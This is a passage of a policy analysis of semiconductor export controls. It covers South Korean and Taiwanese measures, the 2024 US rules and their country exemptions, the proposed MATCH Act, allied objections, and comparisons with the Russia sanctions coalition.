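South Korea's rules on unlisted goods are much weaker for China than for Russia. Seoul restricted the 1,402 items for Russia through its catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods based on their use. On a form in the July 2026 proposal, exporters of catch-all items choose the destination from a list of Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus, which does not include China. A South Korean company that wants to sell an unlisted valve to a Chinese toolmaker is therefore unlikely to need a licence. Seoul evidently has the legal power to restrict ordinary goods for a particular country and has chosen not to use it in this way against China.

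### Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC

Unlike South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, Taiwan restricts sales to named Chinese chip companies. On 10 June 2025 it added Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries to its list of restricted buyers of strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese companies now need government approval before shipping anything to these buyers, according to Fortune's *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech* (2025). The government could therefore stop a Taiwanese supplier from selling SMIC a spare part or a chemical that is on no control list.

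Taiwan's government presented the listing of Huawei and SMIC as part of a routine update. The update added 601 organisations from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Officials said they mainly followed the lists of the United Nations and friendly countries, and cited preventing the spread of weapons as one reason. Bloomberg, quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025), described the aim as limiting the two companies' ability to develop advanced AI chips.

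By the time Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025, Taiwanese companies had little business with them left to lose. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of the American foreign direct product rule, and the United States had put SMIC on its Entity List the same year. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) found that local firms expected little effect because they had already pulled back. The listing still gave Taiwanese officials their own power to block sales, including sales of goods outside American jurisdiction.

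### Leverage and exposure

American pressure worked quickly on South Korea in 2022 because Seoul could escape it by changing its own rules, without giving up much. Washington had a stronger threat on China, because losing American equipment would damage plants in which SK Hynix and Samsung had invested billions of dollars, while the Russia rule threatened only some of their sales. But for most of the period, Washington negotiated waivers for this equipment with the companies and did not publicly tie them to South Korean law, so Seoul had little reason to think that a stricter export list would preserve the waivers.

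South Korea also had much more to lose in China. Yeon estimates that China, including Hong Kong, takes 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, and that chips make up about 20 per cent of the country's exports. These figures imply that chips sold to China and Hong Kong make up roughly an eighth of South Korea's exports. Restricting equipment would give Beijing a reason to retaliate against that trade, though it would not stop the trade directly. In April 2024, when the American request became public, China's foreign ministry said it hoped Seoul would "make the right judgments".

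The companies' plants in China leave Seoul open to pressure from both Washington and Beijing. The plants need American machines, which Washington can restrict, and they are on Chinese territory, where Chinese regulators can act against them. If South Korea matched American controls, it could protect the plants' access to those machines but expose them to Chinese retaliation.

This comparison cannot show how much the target mattered, because Washington asked for different things in each case. In March 2022 it wanted South Korea to control exports of 57 items to Russia, where South Korean companies mostly sold finished consumer goods. In 2024 it wanted controls on exports to China of equipment and technology for the chip industry, which is central to South Korea's economy. Seoul might have resisted a demand that large even if the target had been Russia. South Korea later expanded its Russia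 controls to 1,402 items, which suggests that it was willing to accept a much longer list for Russia, but by then many of its companies had stopped selling there.

Taiwan restricted Huawei and SMIC five years after American law had ended much of its companies' business with them, so the restrictions are also weak evidence of how much Taipei would give up to align with Washington.

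## The 2024 rules that offered exemptions to matching countries

In 2024 the United States twice adapted the exemption it had offered its partners in the Russia controls for use with chips and related technology. In September it exempted trade in quantum computers, advanced transistors and some related tools among countries that had adopted the same controls on them. In December it claimed jurisdiction over almost every advanced chipmaking machine in the world, but exempted exports from 33 countries. The December exemption was worth far more than the September one, which was worth little, but BIS stated no requirement that the 33 countries match its controls.

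### Agreeing controls without Russia

The September rule grew out of "Wassenaar minus one", the practice in which governments use their national lists to control items that Russia has blocked from the Wassenaar list. No treaty requires governments to do this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies*, attributes the new controls to "extensive discussions with international partners". It acknowledges that the relevant multilateral body had not adopted them, and American law still requires the government to seek their adoption there. The bureau gave most of the items their own series of codes so exporters could tell them apart from items on the Wassenaar lists.

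Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) treats the rule as a lasting framework for controls agreed outside the multilateral bodies. Dorsey's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* says more cautiously that the rule may signal a turn towards plurilateral controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it cited its work with like-minded countries against Russia's military.

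This practice avoids the Russian veto, but governments adopt the controls at different times and may choose different items. It also lacks a Wassenaar safeguard that requires members to tell the others when they approve a sale that another member has refused.

The European Union reduced the differences among its members' export controls in November 2025, when it updated its common control list to include the core of the Dutch list. The update also covered quantum computers and machines that print metal parts, two of the fields in the American rule of September 2024.

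### The September 2024 licence exception

The September rule added 18 entries to the American control list and revised nine others. The items include:

- quantum computers, and the cooling systems and low-temperature electronics they need
- technology for making gate-all-around transistors
- certain etching machines and scanning electron microscopes used in the chip industry
- machines that print metal parts, and technology for coatings that protect parts of gas turbine engines.

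BIS required a licence to send these items anywhere in the world, including to allies. It then created an exception called Implemented Export Controls for countries with equivalent technical limits on the same item. Companies can ship the item to and between these countries without applying for a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides eligibility item by item and publishes the results in a table. The first version, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), took effect on 6 September. Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for metal-printing machines. They and Germany also qualified for quantum cooling systems, but France and Canada did not, so an American company could use the exception to send a cooling system to London but not to Paris. Australia and France qualified for low-temperature chips but not for the other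 kind of low-temperature electronics.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Denmark, Finland and Japan to its license exception eligibility table for some items on 17 September, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). A later BIS table lists Norway from 1 November and the Netherlands from 2 December.

The exception gave other governments only a weak reason to match American controls. Even if a country had not adopted a control, BIS would presume approval of licences for exports there, as long as the country belonged to a group made up mostly of Wassenaar members. Matching saved companies paperwork and waiting time, but most could expect to get the goods anyway.

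BIS further weakened the incentive for other countries to match its control on gate-all-around transistors. A general licence let American companies continue existing work with partners in a wider group of countries, including South Korea and Taiwan, whether or not those governments had adopted the control.

The Russia exclusion list freed a partner's exports to Russia from American licensing. The September exception instead eased trade among the partners themselves, so it gave a Japanese company no new freedom to sell to China.

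### Almost every machine contains a chip

In October 2022, Alan Estevez offered to exempt countries that adopted matching controls, but the offer made little difference for equipment because American rules did not apply to most Dutch and Japanese machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this on 2 December 2024 with its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

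The rule created two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. The first applies to machines that BIS considers specific to advanced chip production, when they are going to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The second applies to a wider range of equipment, including machines that also make ordinary chips, but only when organisations marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List are involved. BIS gave this mark to nine newly listed organisations and seven already on the list, according to Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology*.

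Both rules can cover a machine because of a single part inside it. Suppose a Japanese company builds an etching machine without American parts, technology or factory equipment, but the machine contains a control chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with American equipment. That chip is enough to bring the whole machine under American jurisdiction. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rules apply.

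BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for this equipment, so one listed American chip worth $5 brings a $10 million machine under American jurisdiction. A manufacturer could avoid the de minimis rule by replacing the American chip with a Taiwanese one, but the machine would probably still fall under a foreign direct product rule.

Despite this reach, BIS expected the December changes to produce only 75 more licence applications a year. The exemptions help explain the low figure, since they removed the largest foreign toolmakers' home countries from the new requirements.

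### The 33 exempt countries

The exempt countries, all of which belong to the Russia coalition, are Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and 25 of the 27 EU members. The five coalition partners without an exemption are South Korea, Taiwan, Cyprus, Malta and Liechtenstein. Cyprus had a full exclusion from the Russia rules, according to the copy of the exclusion list on CustomsMobile.

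Japan and the Netherlands were the most important countries on the list because they are home to Tokyo Electron, Nikon, ASML and ASM International. Germany, which supplies optics and lasers for lithography machines, was also exempt. The exemptions did not cover South Korea or Taiwan, which have their own equipment makers; Israel, which makes inspection equipment; or Singapore and Malaysia, where foreign toolmakers have factories.

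BIS explained that the exempt governments belonged to multilateral export control bodies and "have the authority to control" the most important equipment. It did not say that they had promised anything. Its explanation does not show why it left out South Korea, which belongs to Wassenaar and had already used its own law to restrict exports of a long list of goods to Russia.

The South Korean press attributed the omission to Seoul's lack of equivalent equipment controls. But the EU did not require all its members to control even the core of the Dutch list until November 2025, eleven months after BIS had exempted 25 of them. BIS seems to have exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they already had their own controls. Washington gave up little by exempting countries with no significant toolmaker, such as Latvia.

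BIS also let other countries avoid the first of the new rules by adopting equivalent controls. To qualify, a government had to list the same equipment and apply the same policy to licence applications. This test was stricter than the one BIS had set for the 33 exempt countries. Japan reportedly did not presume denial and the Dutch decided case by case, so neither would probably have passed. BIS did not publish a list of countries that met the test, but exporters could ask it for an opinion.

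### One etching machine from two countries

Suppose a Japanese company makes a machine that etches holes for DRAM. The holes are less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, so the second rule covers the machine. A Chinese memory factory marked with Footnote 5 orders two of the machines. The company plans to ship one from Japan and the other from its plant in Malaysia.

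Both machines contain a control chip made with American equipment, so both fall under American jurisdiction. The machine from Japan needs no American licence because Japan is exempt. If Japan controls this type of machine, Japanese officials decide whether the company can ship it. Otherwise, the company can ship it freely.

The machine from Malaysia needs an American licence, although the same company's identical machine from Japan does not. BIS might still grant the licence. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made machine that needs no American licence can do the same job, unless the factory's entry on the Entity List says otherwise. The company could argue that its own machine from Japan meets this condition. The exemption for Japan may therefore also weaken the restriction on Malaysia.

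The result would be different again for a machine from South Korea, or for one that makes the deep vertical connections between stacked chips. The first rule covers machines that make these connections, no matter which Chinese factory is buying.

| Shipped from | DRAM etching machine for a factory marked with Footnote 5 | Machine that etches connections for stacked chips, for any factory in China |
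|---|---|---|
| Japan | No American licence | No American licence |
| South Korea | Licence, unless Seoul has equivalent controls | Licence, unless Seoul has equivalent controls |
| Malaysia or Taiwan | Licence | Licence, unless the government has equivalent controls |

South Korea's position is the closest to the 2022 bargain, because South Korea could free its exporters from American licensing by adopting its own control. Malaysia and Taiwan did not have that option for the DRAM machine.

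### No exemption for high-bandwidth memory

The December rule also controlled high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that supply data to AI processors. If the memory is too slow, the processor cannot work at full speed. BIS said China's own advanced chips relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, so restricting it would slow China's efforts to replace American AI chips.

The control uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

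memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A memory stack that transfers 400 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The control applies above 2, and BIS said every stack then in production exceeded that. BIS divided bandwidth by area so that a chip designer could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

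An existing foreign direct product rule let BIS apply the control to memory made abroad, and BIS exempted no country. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need American licences to send these stacks from South Korea to China, regardless of South Korean law. BIS applies a presumption of denial if the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in China. It allows some less advanced memory to go to packaging plants in China without a licence, under conditions meant to stop the stacks from ending up in controlled AI chips. For example, a supplier that gets its stacks back inside finished chips must check the number and resolve or report any discrepancy of more than 1 per cent.

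The rule gave Seoul no reason to match the American control on this product, because South Korean companies would still have needed American licences even if their government had done so.

BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, dropping the 18-nanometre threshold that American officials had asked Seoul nine months earlier to adopt. Manufacturers could fit more memory into the same area without crossing that threshold, so the new definition uses the size of each memory cell and the amount of memory in a given area. If Seoul had agreed to the request, it would have needed to change its rules again to match the new American definition.

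### How the exemptions compare with the Russia list

| | Russia exclusion list, 2022 | September 2024 exception | December 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade it freed from American licensing | Partners' exports of certain foreign-made goods to Russia | Exports of listed items to and among matching countries | Exempt countries' exports of certain chipmaking equipment to China |
| What governments had to match | "Substantially similar" controls on Russia | Equivalent technical limits for each item | No stated requirement |
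| When BIS gave the exemption | After a commitment, sometimes before the partner's controls were in force | After the government had adopted the control | When it issued the rule |
| Scope | Full for every partner | Different for each country and item | The same for all 33 countries |
| How BIS could withdraw it | By amending the list | By amending the table | By amending the list |

BIS could withdraw any of these exemptions fairly easily, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it change its rules without notice or public comment. But the threat of withdrawal works best when a government knows what it must do to keep its exemption. Russia partners knew they had to maintain controls similar to the American ones. The September exception had an even clearer test, but a country that lost the exception would usually face only more licence applications.

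Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could have lost much of their advanced business in China if Washington had withdrawn the December exemption. The rule therefore gave Washington a serious threat to use against these allies, but BIS had not said publicly what either government must do to keep the exemption, such as restricting servicing or refusing more licences.

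## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies in 2026

The December 2024 rule gave Washington a way to threaten Dutch and Japanese toolmakers but set no conditions for their governments. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set conditions and a deadline. If an ally that makes important chipmaking equipment did not match American controls on China in time, the Commerce Department would have to control that ally's exports under American law. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. By 8 December, a softer version was in the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

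Congress took up chip controls after the executive branch had largely stopped adding them. BIS had not substantively updated its rules on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk.

### What the original bill covered

The April version, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), combined a ban on certain equipment for all of China with a ban on almost any item for certain factories.

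The countrywide ban covered machines and components that China and a few other "countries of concern" could not make in high volume to the standard of the market leader. Officials would have 60 days to draw up the list, which had to include all machines for immersion DUV lithography, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and making the vertical connections in stacked chips. Unlike the Dutch and American rules, the bill set no threshold for overlay (alignment accuracy), so ASML could not have sold even its oldest immersion model to a Chinese company making ordinary chips for cars.

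The countrywide ban exempted existing factories that remained foreign-owned. Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China would therefore have avoided the ban but would still have needed their annual American licences.

The second ban applied to "covered facilities". These included:

- factories in China that make advanced chips, again excluding existing foreign-owned ones
- any facility that SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC owned or controlled, or ever had
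- the facilities of every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment
- the facilities of companies that had joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms.

For covered facilities, the bill applied to anything that American export rules could cover, including a foreign product with one chip made using American technology. Suppose a German company wanted to sell the Chinese toolmaker Naura a power supply containing such a chip. The Dutch and Japanese rules control only listed items for such buyers. Under the April bill, Washington would have asked Germany to block the sale and, if Germany did not, would have prohibited it.

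To address the servicing gap, the bill also required licences for servicing equipment at covered facilities, with a policy of denial. It defined servicing to include both remote and on-site work, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. Under the bill, Dutch engineers could no longer have adjusted a machine at SMIC, even if they brought no controlled parts or software.

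### The deadline and its consequences

Once the bill became law, the Commerce and State Departments would have to start negotiating with every ally that made covered equipment. After 150 days, they would have to certify to Congress that all those allies had adopted equivalent controls, or list the ones that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

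Commerce would then have to impose American controls on exports from the countries on the list, which it could do in two ways. If the Netherlands missed the deadline and ASML wanted to ship an immersion machine to Hua Hong, Commerce could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine, for example because of the chips inside it. Or it could forbid the use of an essential American part, such as a light source from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, in machines bound for China.

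If an ally adopted the required measures later, Commerce could lift the American controls on goods from that country. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own controls.

The original deadline of 150 days was tight compared with the time allies took in 2023. Japan's equipment controls took effect 114 days after it announced them, and the Netherlands' took effect 177 days after its minister's letter to parliament. Both governments had already agreed with Washington in outline before those periods began, whereas the 150 days had to cover negotiation as well.

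### How the Senate and House versions differed

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), was a little gentler. Its sponsors described an agreement, secured partly through "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable way to align controls, but they did not specify the incentives.

| | House, as introduced | Senate, as introduced | House committee text |
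|---|---|---|---|
| Time for diplomacy | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | Officials cannot certify that all allies match | Officials find that an ally has not matched, talks have failed and delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that all allies match |
| Sales to covered factories | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
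| Servicing at those factories | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The House and Senate versions differ in one important respect, the trigger for American controls, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. The House version imposes the controls automatically if an ally has not adopted matching controls. The Senate version first requires officials to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with that country and that waiting would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to keep negotiating might be reluctant to certify either point, and the Senate text does not specify what happens if it certifies nothing.

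The Senate bill also gave officials a clearer test for which machines to cover. A type of machine would generally be exempt only if the countries of concern could already meet 75 per cent of their own demand for it with tools that chipmakers elsewhere would buy as readily as the market leader's. But the bill covered immersion lithography and several other types of machine regardless of this test.

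### What changed after lobbying

The April bill alarmed chipmaking equipment companies in the United States as well as abroad. Besides making allies match existing American controls, it added new restrictions that would have cost American firms sales too. Freifeld of Reuters quotes an expert who said the bill had become a "runaway train".

Michael Baumgartner, the Washington Republican who had introduced the bill, replaced it with a narrower text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The replacement dropped many of the new restrictions, including the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. It kept the countrywide ban on immersion lithography machines and the ban on foreign sales to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC factories that American suppliers could not serve.

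*US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* (Tom's Hardware) calls the change on cryogenic etching "somewhat cosmetic" because existing controls already kept these machines from Chinese chipmakers. This applies more to Lam's machines than to Tokyo Electron's, because the December 2024 rule exempts exports from Japan.

The new text moved the allies' deadline from 150 days to 240 but shortened the possible extension, so the longest they could delay American controls rose from 240 days to 300. It also stated that Commerce could remove "existing license exemptions" for allied suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands could therefore lose the exemptions they had received in December 2024 if they failed to meet published conditions.

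Lawmakers also softened the servicing clause, though how much is unclear. Freifeld reported that applications would no longer face a policy of denial, and under the substitute bill allies would only have to require a licence. But the bill also requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This requirement immediately follows a clause on the presumption of denial for sales. The Dutch government expects that presumption to apply to servicing as well, according to *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026).

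### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the narrower bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, after adopting a further amendment by Baumgartner, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated legislation. His proposal, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240-day deadline and required officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists of equipment and factories. It also let officials send certifications and reports to Congress confidentially. This could help a government that was willing to refuse more licences but did not want to announce it to Beijing, although it would make it harder for companies and the public to learn what the allies had agreed.

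By mid-July the MATCH Act was one of three chip measures that lawmakers were trying to attach to the defence bill. The other two would give Congress a say over exports of advanced AI chips and require companies to track their chips abroad. All three faced significant opposition from the technology industry, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

The measures gained support as lawmakers investigated how Chinese buyers had obtained American AI chips. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because the Senate's MATCH bill had gone to his committee.

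The text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), came out on 8 December. It includes the MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that foreign companies may currently export to China. The article does not specify the deadline for allies. The House could vote as early as that week, and the Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill.

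### The sponsors' case

Sponsors argue that Washington has restricted its own companies and waited years for allies to do the same. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA cannot service machines at advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Such work provides up to 25 per cent of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026), the Senate sponsors promised to close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes". The House committee's text also forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

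They also make a security argument. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these machines and parts "China can't make their own chips" and probably could not for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

Mast overstates what the bill could do. Chinese factories already have many foreign machines, and ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level needed for advanced chip production. Some experts it cites expect machines in Chinese factories to become unusable within a year without foreign servicing. But ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, who could go to work for the chipmakers.

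Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. An immersion machine needs new lasers from time to time, which ASML usually gets from Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised vendors sell copies of many other parts. A servicing ban would probably do the most damage in lithography, because China has no good replacement for the machines.

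By passing the act, Congress could also strengthen the administration's position in talks with Beijing. ChinaTalk suggests that American negotiators could tell China that the law bars them from trading away equipment controls. But it expects the administration to enforce the law as little as it can, which would weaken the threat to allies.

### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government opposes the bill mainly because it would apply American law to exports from the Netherlands. A member of parliament asked what the bill would mean for ASML, noting that the company earned 33 per cent of its revenue from China in 2025 and expected about 20 per cent in 2026. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, replied in May that each country was responsible for its own export controls, and put the possible loss of revenue second to that objection.

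Dutch leaders took this message to Washington more than once in 2026. The prime minister and two other ministers raised it during a visit by the Dutch king and queen. In June, Sjoerdsma discussed the bill with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' security concerns about chip technology. But the bill calls for a presumption of denial for China, which conflicts with the country-neutral, case-by-case Dutch policy. The bill does allow other policies with "the same practical effect". A Dutch rule that did not mention China could therefore qualify if officials refused nearly all the relevant Chinese applications, although case-by-case review would then be a formality.

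Japan and South Korea face the same deadline, because the bill covers any ally that makes the listed equipment. Japan's Tokyo Electron could lose a large servicing business. The change would be smaller in one respect for South Korea, which never received the December 2024 exemption. Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands had discussed the bill with other countries that have the technology, but declined to disclose what they had said.

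### China's warning to companies

In April, China's embassy in Washington criticised the bill, accusing the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade". In July, Beijing called the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China has also prepared a legal response, a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. According to *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), China plans to list foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. ASML could end up on that list if it stopped servicing a machine at SMIC because of an American rule.

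American jurisdiction would therefore protect allies less from retaliation, since China could punish a company whose government had no part in the rule. ASML might be safer from this decree under a Dutch rule, because the Netherlands would be regulating its own exports. China could still retaliate against the Netherlands in other ways.

### The same bargain as in 2022?

Under both the Russia rule and the MATCH Act, allies can avoid American jurisdiction by controlling exports themselves. In 2022, however, the first partners committed to matching controls before BIS published its rule. The MATCH Act is aimed at governments that have been negotiating with Washington since 2021 and have agreed to only part of what it wants. If they still disagreed at the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their exports without an agreement.

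The MATCH Act would also set a stricter test for exemptions. For Russia, BIS listed partners that had only promised to impose their own controls. Under the MATCH Act's test, Japan would have had to wait at least until its fuller ban took effect on 18 March 2022. Washington would also have had to examine how Japanese officials handled licence applications, because under the House text an ally could lose its exemption by licensing too freely, even if its law stayed unchanged.

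In 2022, governments that already wanted to punish Russia found it easier to join the coalition because they stood to lose the sales anyway. The Dutch government does not want to refuse almost every sale of this equipment to China, so for now the MATCH Act mainly offers it the right to enforce a policy it would not have chosen.

### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The closest precedent is a dispute over a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop the project. In 1982, having barely consulted its allies, it ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work on the pipeline, and extended the ban to European firms using American technology under licence.

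European governments sympathised with American anger over Poland but rejected the US claim to control companies in Europe. They ordered the companies to resume work, and the US administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

ChinaTalk argues that the comparison with the pipeline is weak, partly because the MATCH Act would follow years of talks and give allies more time to act. European leaders regarded the pipeline as vital because it would reduce their dependence on oil-producing countries they considered unreliable, while chipmaking equipment matters mainly to a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted American jurisdiction when the United States uses it to stop banned machines from reaching China through other countries.

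The second point understates what the Dutch government is defending. Sjoerdsma objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports, and Europeans objected to the same kind of control in 1982. Accepting American help against smuggling through Malaysia would concede much less than accepting an American veto over shipments from the Netherlands.

European governments might find it harder to resist this time. Sjoerdsma told parliament that EU law has ways to limit the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about using them. Even if the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep exporting, it could not make an American supplier deliver the light sources. The United States would also find it harder to back down. Reagan could withdraw his own order, but under the House version of the MATCH Act, Commerce would have to keep its controls until the ally matched them, the law expired,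 or Congress changed it.

### Alternatives to a deadline

The STRIDE Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in November 2025, relies on diplomacy, which American officials have been trying since January 2021. It would direct the secretary of state to seek common export controls with allies across the semiconductor supply chain, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 44 to 0 on the same day that eight members voted against the MATCH Act.

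The administration could also put conditions on the exemptions it already gives. BIS can change the December 2024 list of exempt countries without a new law, so it could tell Japan and the Netherlands to require licenses for servicing at advanced Chinese factories by a certain date or lose their exemptions. This would be more flexible than the MATCH Act, since officials could accept a partial offer or drop the threat if talks went well. Allies might take the threat less seriously for the same reason.

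A more ambitious option is a new regime for chip technology, limited to the main producers. Its members could adopt controls without Russia's consent, agree on which items to list and how to treat licence applications, and tell one another about refusals. In return, Washington would probably have to give up some freedom, for example by consulting the other members before it changed its own lists. The Netherlands has already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Joining a regime with common licensing rules would be a bigger commitment, because the Dutch still insist on deciding each application themselves.

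## Speed and breadth measured on the same scales

Japan completed its controls on Russia 22 days after the American rule, but its first controls on chipmaking equipment for China came 289 days after the American ones. Allied controls on China also have looser licensing and fewer limits on buyers and servicing. Fewer governments take part, but three of them are home to companies that make over 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, which makes the smaller number less important. Most of what China bought from the largest equipment makers in 2024 went to firms that even the United States had not yet restricted.

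### The two efforts side by side

Adding up the days in each calendar month gives:

- **South Korea on Russia**, 24 February to 4 March 2022: 4 + 4 = 8 days
- **Japan on China**, 7 October 2022 to 23 July 2023: 24 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 23 = 289 days
- **The Netherlands on China**, 7 October 2022 to 1 September 2023: 289 + 8 + 31 + 1 = 329 days

The South Korean figure measures the time to the American exemption, not to Seoul's own new controls. Exemption dates are an even worse guide to Taiwan's speed. Taipei gave its support early, but the notice BIS cites for Taiwan's exemption is dated 27 February 2023, 368 days after the American rule.

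| | Russia | China: chips and chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Days from American rule to ally's rule in force | EU 2, UK 5, Japan 9 and 22; South Korea 8 to exemption | Japan 289, Netherlands 329 |
| Governments | 39 | 3 in 2023; 29 for newer immersion machines since November 2025 |
| Items covered | Most listed dual-use technology, later many ordinary industrial goods | Advanced chips (US); selected equipment, including 23 types in Japan and a shorter first list in the Netherlands |
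| Licensing policy | Refusal, with narrow exceptions | US presumes denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories; Dutch decide case by case; Japan has no presumption of denial |
| Named users | 49 on the first American list; partners used their own lists or financial sanctions | Many on American lists; Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC; Japan and the Netherlands restrict some tools for certain users |
| Servicing | EU bans repair of aviation and space goods; UK restricts technical assistance | US requires licences at advanced factories; Japan and the Netherlands have no general requirement |
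| Joint updates | Shared priority list and regular four-party meetings in 2023 and 2024 | No published procedure |

The Russia coalition was also faster when measured from the start of talks. Japan finished its Russia controls about seven weeks after detailed talks began, while its China controls took effect two and a half years after Washington first raised them. Counting from the American rule favours the Russia coalition because its officials had already spent about a month agreeing on the controls by then.

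The delay in the chip controls on China also continued after the January 2023 understanding. Japan took about six months to put its part into force, and the Netherlands took about seven.

Later changes were slow too. The United States extended its controls to older immersion machines in October 2023, and the Dutch followed almost eleven months later. In October 2024 the leaders of a congressional committee warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls would lose their effect if updates took a year or more, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation of the five largest toolmakers by the House Select Committee on the CCP. CoCom's members, by contrast, periodically reviewed their lists together and coordinated licensing, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. The article also reports that Taiwan has accepted a broader duty, under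 a trade agreement with Washington, to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

### Why 39 governments against three is misleading

If a Russian factory wants 1,000 microcontrollers, distributors in almost any country can buy them and send them on in a small parcel. Each government that joins the coalition therefore closes a possible route, even if its country makes no chips. This makes the number of members a meaningful measure here, although the 39 members did not include China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, through which most of the trade moved.

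Portugal's membership would add almost nothing to controls on immersion lithography machines. Only ASML and Nikon make them, and a trader in Portugal could not quietly buy one and forward it to SMIC.

The EU's November 2025 update of its common control list raised the number of governments controlling newer immersion lithography machines from three to 29, including the United States and Japan. The 26 additional governments brought no new supplier under control, because Dutch and Japanese rules already covered both manufacturers.

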